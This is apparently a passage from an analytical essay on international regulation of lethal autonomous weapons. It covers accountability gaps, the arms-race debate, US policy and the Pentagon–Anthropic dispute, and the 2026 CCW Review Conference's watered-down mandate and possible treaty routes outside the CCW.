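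Suppose the drone hits a civilian truck. If the commander knew that civilians used the road and sent the drone anyway, the commander is responsible under any of these standards. Responsibility is harder to assign if the commander took reasonable care and the drone mistook the truck for an armoured carrier. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and in this case nobody had either. The commander can blame the software, the programmers can say they could not test for every battlefield, and the reviewers can say the drone passed their review. Amoroso and Tamburrini conclude that there may be nobody to punish, and they do not think compensation from the state can replace a criminal trial.

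But a pilot who mistakes a truck for a carrier in good faith does not usually commit a war crime either. The difference is that investigators can ask a pilot what was visible and whether the mistake was reasonable. With the drone, they can only examine the decision to launch it and the testing behind it, which is useful only if someone has kept the records. Roff and Moyes suggest widening commanders' liability to cover recklessness or dereliction of duty, which would give commanders a reason to keep the area small.

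### Whether there is an arms race

Much of the urgency of Haner and Garcia's case comes from the arms race named in their title. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military competition in AI is not an arms race. Scholars usually reserve the term for rivals who build up their weapons unusually fast in response to each other. Scharre argued that military AI made up too small a share of defence spending to qualify, and that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like the computer than the missile. He still thought the competition was dangerous, because governments that believe they are in a race may cut corners on testing.

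A supporter of Haner and Garcia can reply that most of the dangers they describe do not depend on the label "arms race". Drones can spread to armed groups whether or not defence budgets are growing unusually fast. The label matters more for choosing a remedy. If the main danger is haste, common testing standards might reduce it even if no state accepted a ban.

By late 2026 the United States was in a hurry. In September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it should begin operating by 1 October 2027. But the command will also handle remotely piloted drones, and a reorganisation in one country does not prove that rivals are driving each other's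 build-up. Scharre's warning has clearer support. Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut its operational testing office by two thirds, and the Senate bill would make that same office responsible for testing autonomous weapons.

### Whether national policy is a reliable safeguard

The case against a treaty depends heavily on governments restraining themselves. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, tested that restraint in early 2026. On 9 January Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove contract terms that kept its models out of fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February Hegseth directed that the company be labelled a "supply chain risk", and the Pentagon soon signed a deal with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI.

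Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats the dispute as a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to maintain meaningful safeguards. It also says that a January memo "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgement. That seems wrong, or at least premature, because in the summer Liang still described the requirement as part of the directive.

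Horowitz thinks the dispute was needless. He told Schneider that Anthropic was right that large language models were not ready to run autonomous weapons, but as far as he knew, the Pentagon had not asked for this. Anthropic also did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle. Horowitz complained that nobody knows what "fully autonomous weapons" means, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, likewise finds no agreed definition. Horowitz thinks the law of war and the Pentagon's rules on the use of force keep people responsible whatever a supplier's contract contains. Anyone who expects the Pentagon to break the law has a reason not to sell it anything, whether or not it is for autonomous weapons.

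Horowitz is more convincing about what the Pentagon wanted in February, but later events support Human Rights Watch's doubts about how long the safeguards will last. The June memorandum ordered the directive rewritten, and Nguyen and Horowitz note in a Council on Foreign Relations commentary that it also required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use. Amoroso and Tamburrini had warned in 2021 that a weapon that fails an American review one year could pass the next because the policy had changed. Gallego objects on more practical grounds. If a hastily approved weapon kills an ally's civilians, the ally may close its bases to US forces, so an enemy has a motive to trick the weapon into killing those civilians.

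Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the rewrite because armed forces want reliable weapons. He added that Congress could make a difference by writing the central role of human decision-making into law. A statute would stop a defence secretary from unilaterally dropping the standard, but it would not bind Russia or China, or give them much more reason to trust what American software does after launch.

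## Whether the UN talks can produce a treaty

Only an international rule could bind the United States, Russia and China, and the states in the CCW have been discussing one since 2014. Garcia first hoped that a great power would champion such a rule and that states would negotiate it in a forum without a veto. Haner and Garcia later hoped the European Union would lead. The seven years of diplomacy since then provide evidence on all three ideas.

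### Growing support before 2026

The first opportunity was the Review Conference of December 2021. Many states wanted to open treaty negotiations, but the conference could agree only that the expert group should "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". In 2023 states asked the group for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The instrument could therefore be a treaty or a list of voluntary guidelines.

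Supporters of a treaty also turned to the UN General Assembly, where no single state can block a resolution. Its resolutions on the subject are not binding, but the plenary votes show that support was broad.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views |
| 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Consultations in New York, open to all UN members |
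| 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Completion of the expert group's elements, with a view to negotiations |

Russia opposed all three resolutions. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution but against the 2025 one, so the treaty's supporters lost the vote of the country whose consent they most needed.

On 29 October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which votes on disarmament resolutions before they reach the plenary, called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The vote was 163 to 5, with nine abstentions. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States, but not China, voted against, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Such totals overstate support for a treaty, because "instrument" leaves open whether the rules would be binding. The Stop Killer Robots campaign's November count, in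 *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, was much lower, though the CCW also has fewer members than the General Assembly.

The expert group, under a Dutch chair, began drafting the elements in 2024. In September 2025, Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was already a sufficient basis for negotiations. By September 2026, Automated Decision Research counted more than 70 states that took that view.

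On 5 September 2026 the group agreed on a text. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Geo News, 2026), an AFP report, describes it as a definition of the weapons that nearly 130 countries accepted and a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The definition is useful because the lack of one had been a standard reason for delay. But Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls the group's report "heavily watered-down" and blames the United States and Russia for weakening it.

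### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

There were two proposals before the Review Conference opened on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the committee on the mandate, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with the draft protocol ready by the end. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations, urged delegates to agree on a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

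Russia initially blocked the agenda, so delegates did much of the week's work in informal meetings. The United States proposed five years of discussion on non-binding guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (Foulkes, 2026). A clear majority backed Schialer's plan early in the week. Løvold gives the most detailed account of what happened to it afterwards. Lex International, which publishes his newsletter, campaigns for a treaty, but the news agencies' shorter reports describe the same outcome.

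- **Thursday evening, 19 November.** The main parts of the text were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. The alternative to "negotiate" was "consider and formulate", the verbs of the 2023 mandate. "Instrument or instruments" had appeared as a substitute for "protocol".
- **Friday afternoon.** A new draft proposed negotiating a "framework protocol", which would mainly specify and codify existing law. Delegates were unsure what the term meant, since the CCW is itself a framework for protocols.
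- **Friday night.** "Framework protocol" became "protocol", then an instrument that states would presume to be a protocol, and finally an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
- **About 2:00 on Saturday.** The draft was now to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions".
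- **By 3:30.** "Elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Delegates said privately that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. A Brazilian diplomat said the states that wanted a treaty kept giving way because they feared leaving with nothing (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*).

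The verb in the CCW group's mandate probably matters less than the group's other limits. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the resulting binding treaty in 2024. That committee knew it was writing a convention, and it could vote if consensus failed. The CCW group cannot vote, and it must report in 2028 on an instrument whose legal force is undecided. Nothing in its mandate requires that instrument to forbid any weapon.

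Officials in Geneva presented this as a first step. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes the Swiss foreign ministry calling it "a significant step forward". The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said it showed that diplomacy could still produce results in a divided world. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, was more guarded, calling the deal a significant achievement but accepting that the glass may be half empty (*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, Associated Press via ABC News, 2026).

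Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for controls on AI, called the result "an empty agreement". Stop Killer Robots had said beforehand that states should reject any mandate without a specified outcome, and by that test the conference failed. Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that a diplomat from a country that supports new laws told Reuters the result was disappointing but "could have been much worse".

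The 2026 mandate goes somewhat further than the earlier ones. States asked the group for possible measures in 2021, elements of an instrument in 2023 and an instrument in 2026. At the end of 2028 the group may have a finished text to adopt for the first time. But governments are divided over whether the rules will be law. The 2026 mandate leaves that question as open as the 2023 mandate did, and Russia and the United States can each still veto a decision on it.

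### What the European Union did

The European Union did not lead in the way Haner and Garcia recommended, and doing so in the CCW would have been difficult. All 27 member states are parties to the convention, but the Union itself is only an observer, so it can speak but cannot take part in consensus decisions.

In November 2026 even the European Union's right to speak was in dispute. Russia complained that the EU had used its speaking time to "politicise the discussion" by condemning the invasion of Ukraine. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that Russia wanted to confine observers to one slot at the end of the day, and to stop the whole slot if any state complained that an observer was being political. Ireland, which held the presidency of the EU Council, called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say. The United States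 and Britain also objected. Because of the dispute, two smaller CCW meetings the week before had ended without adopting an agenda, and the Review Conference lost formal sessions.

The European Union's prominent role in the dispute over the invasion of Ukraine gave Russia a procedural excuse to delay the weapons talks, though any government that condemned the invasion would have annoyed Russia. Nobody could have been expected to foresee this drawback of European leadership in 2019.

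EU members remained divided, though less widely than before. Austria, Belgium and Ireland were among the seven states asking for a protocol within a year. Stanciuc reports that France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, while Germany backed an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. In 2019 both had wanted a political declaration with no legal force, so France had moved about halfway towards supporting a treaty, and Germany less far. Neither of these countries, the EU's two largest members, was yet asking for what the European Parliament had demanded in 2018.

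The Union has been more effective at restricting its own spending. Haner and Garcia expected the European Defence Fund to make Europe a leader in the technology. The Fund's 2021 regulation bars spending on lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over strikes against people. This rule is binding and uses the campaigners' standard, but it applies only to projects that the Fund pays for. A member state can still develop such a weapon from its national budget. The Union's AI Act of 2024 exempts military systems.

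### The search for a champion

None of the Security Council's five permanent members took the role that Garcia had offered France in 2017. Russia and the United States opposed negotiations. According to Stanciuc, two EU diplomats listed Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the governments resisting binding rules. France's hybrid document was a compromise between the camps. China had said since 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but in a 2022 paper it defined the unacceptable ones so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify. One condition was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started.

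Smaller states did most of the diplomatic work toward a treaty. Costa Rica hosted a conference in February 2023 at which Latin American and Caribbean governments called for one. Austria led the General Assembly resolutions and brought delegations from more than 140 countries to Vienna in April 2024. Relying on smaller states is less of a handicap than Garcia's request implies, since Canada and Norway, which championed the landmine and cluster munition bans, were not permanent members of the Security Council either. But those two governments invited willing states to negotiate a treaty outside the UN talks, which Austria had not done by the time of the Review Conference.

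### Leaving the CCW

The bans on landmines and cluster munitions both followed a failure in the CCW much like the one in 2026. In May 1996 CCW members agreed only to restrict landmines. That October Canada invited governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a ban. They negotiated it in Oslo under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote, so the conference could refuse the exceptions the United States asked for, including one for Korea. In December 1997, 122 states signed. The CCW's 2006 Review Conference did not agree to negotiate on cluster munitions, so Norway started separate talks in February 2007, and governments adopted the ban in Dublin 15 months later.

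In such a process, states usually commit themselves to the goal before they take part. This makes a strong text more likely and leaves opponents little chance to weaken it, but it gives them an easy reason to stay away. Someone has to pay for the meetings, and governments have to risk annoying an ally. Grete Herlofson, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway to prepare a "parallel process" just before the 2026 conference. Immediately after the conference, Chronicle.lu attributed the idea to observers and former military officials and mentioned no government offering to host.

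The General Assembly could instead open negotiations by a vote, with every UN member entitled to attend, including the 60 or so that have not joined the CCW. It did so for the 2017 nuclear weapons ban, after 113 states voted to start talks. The 98 states that Stop Killer Robots counted in Geneva are not far short of that number, and they do not include countries outside the CCW. Opponents could also attend and might spend months diluting the text, but they could not stop a majority from adopting it.

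However, some of the 163 states that voted for talks in October would probably not join talks outside the CCW, because they voted for negotiations in a forum that includes the military powers. Belgium warned that month that failure would "significantly weaken" confidence in the CCW. The November mandate gives hesitant governments a reason to wait until 2028 before deciding that the CCW has failed.

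### What a treaty without the military powers would achieve

The main objection to leaving the talks is that an autonomous weapons treaty without the United States, Russia and China would bind governments that have few such weapons but not the leading developers. The nuclear ban has the same problem. No nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations or has joined since, and the treaty has not removed any warheads.

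Supporters reply that a treaty sets a standard that outsiders find hard to ignore. The cluster munitions ban provides evidence for both sides. Textron, the last American manufacturer, stopped making these weapons in 2016, citing falling orders and the political climate, although the United States had never joined the ban. But in 2023 the United States sent cluster munitions from its stocks to Ukraine, and in 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the ban. Stigma seems to affect peacetime sales and investment more reliably than the choices of an army short of shells.

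Haner and Garcia's best argument for international rules is that a treaty could still limit the spread of these weapons. Forces other than the great powers also kill civilians with drones. Foulkes cites a UN finding that drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, though people were still controlling those drones. The cluster munitions ban forbids its members to help anyone do what it prohibits. A similar clause for autonomous weapons could stop companies in member states from selling components or targeting software to a buyer in a civil war. The clause would work much better if Israel, South Korea and Turkey joined the treaty, because they all export drones or armed robots. However, all three reportedly resisted binding rules in Geneva.

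Stigma also depends on how campaigners describe the weapon. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), Elvira Rosert and the political scientist Frank Sauer compare the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots with the campaigns against blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions. They conclude that its strategy was unlikely to succeed because it copied those campaigns too closely. A drone may look the same with or without autonomy, so campaigners can't rely on photographs of the weapon as they could with landmines.

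The earlier campaigns also relied on evidence that the weapons could not spare civilians. This argument is risky for autonomous weapons, because better sensors and software may enable them to spare civilians. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Rosert and Sauer had already proposed putting the argument from human dignity first instead. They argue that a machine that kills people by processing data about them treats them as objects, however accurate it is.

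Campaigners have since taken up much of this, starting with the limits on targeting people in the Campaign's treaty text of November 2019. The International Committee of the Red Cross made a similar moral argument in November 2026, when its legal adviser Georgia Hinds said that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm is "not something that you can fix with better technology". The dignity argument applies however accurate the weapons become, but it is a weaker reason to ban weapons that attack only radars or empty vehicles. A government at war would also have to accept a military disadvantage for a moral reason, and neither Russia nor the United States has shown any sign in Geneva that it would.

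### Agreements outside the weapons talks

The military powers have shown more interest in general statements about human control. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the published accounts of their meeting included this commitment. After Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a much wider agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. China's account had only a general line about keeping AI "always under human control".

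Bessent's version would settle little even if it were put in writing. A commander who switches on an autonomous weapon is involved in a military decision, so the US directive already satisfies it, as would Russia's preference for letting each state choose its own methods of control. Bessent's version would still be useful because it would give Washington and Beijing something to discuss in more detail, perhaps starting with systems that might react to each other in a crisis.

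Britain made a broader proposal on 30 November, nine days after the Review Conference ended. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that it would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact", under which nations would agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The United States, Russia and China all belong to the G20, so it is a more useful forum than a treaty conference they would boycott. But G20 declarations have no legal force and also need consensus, and the announcement concerns AI in general. Unless the compact mentions weapons, a government could sign it and still oppose a protocol in Geneva, as Britain was reportedly doing that month.
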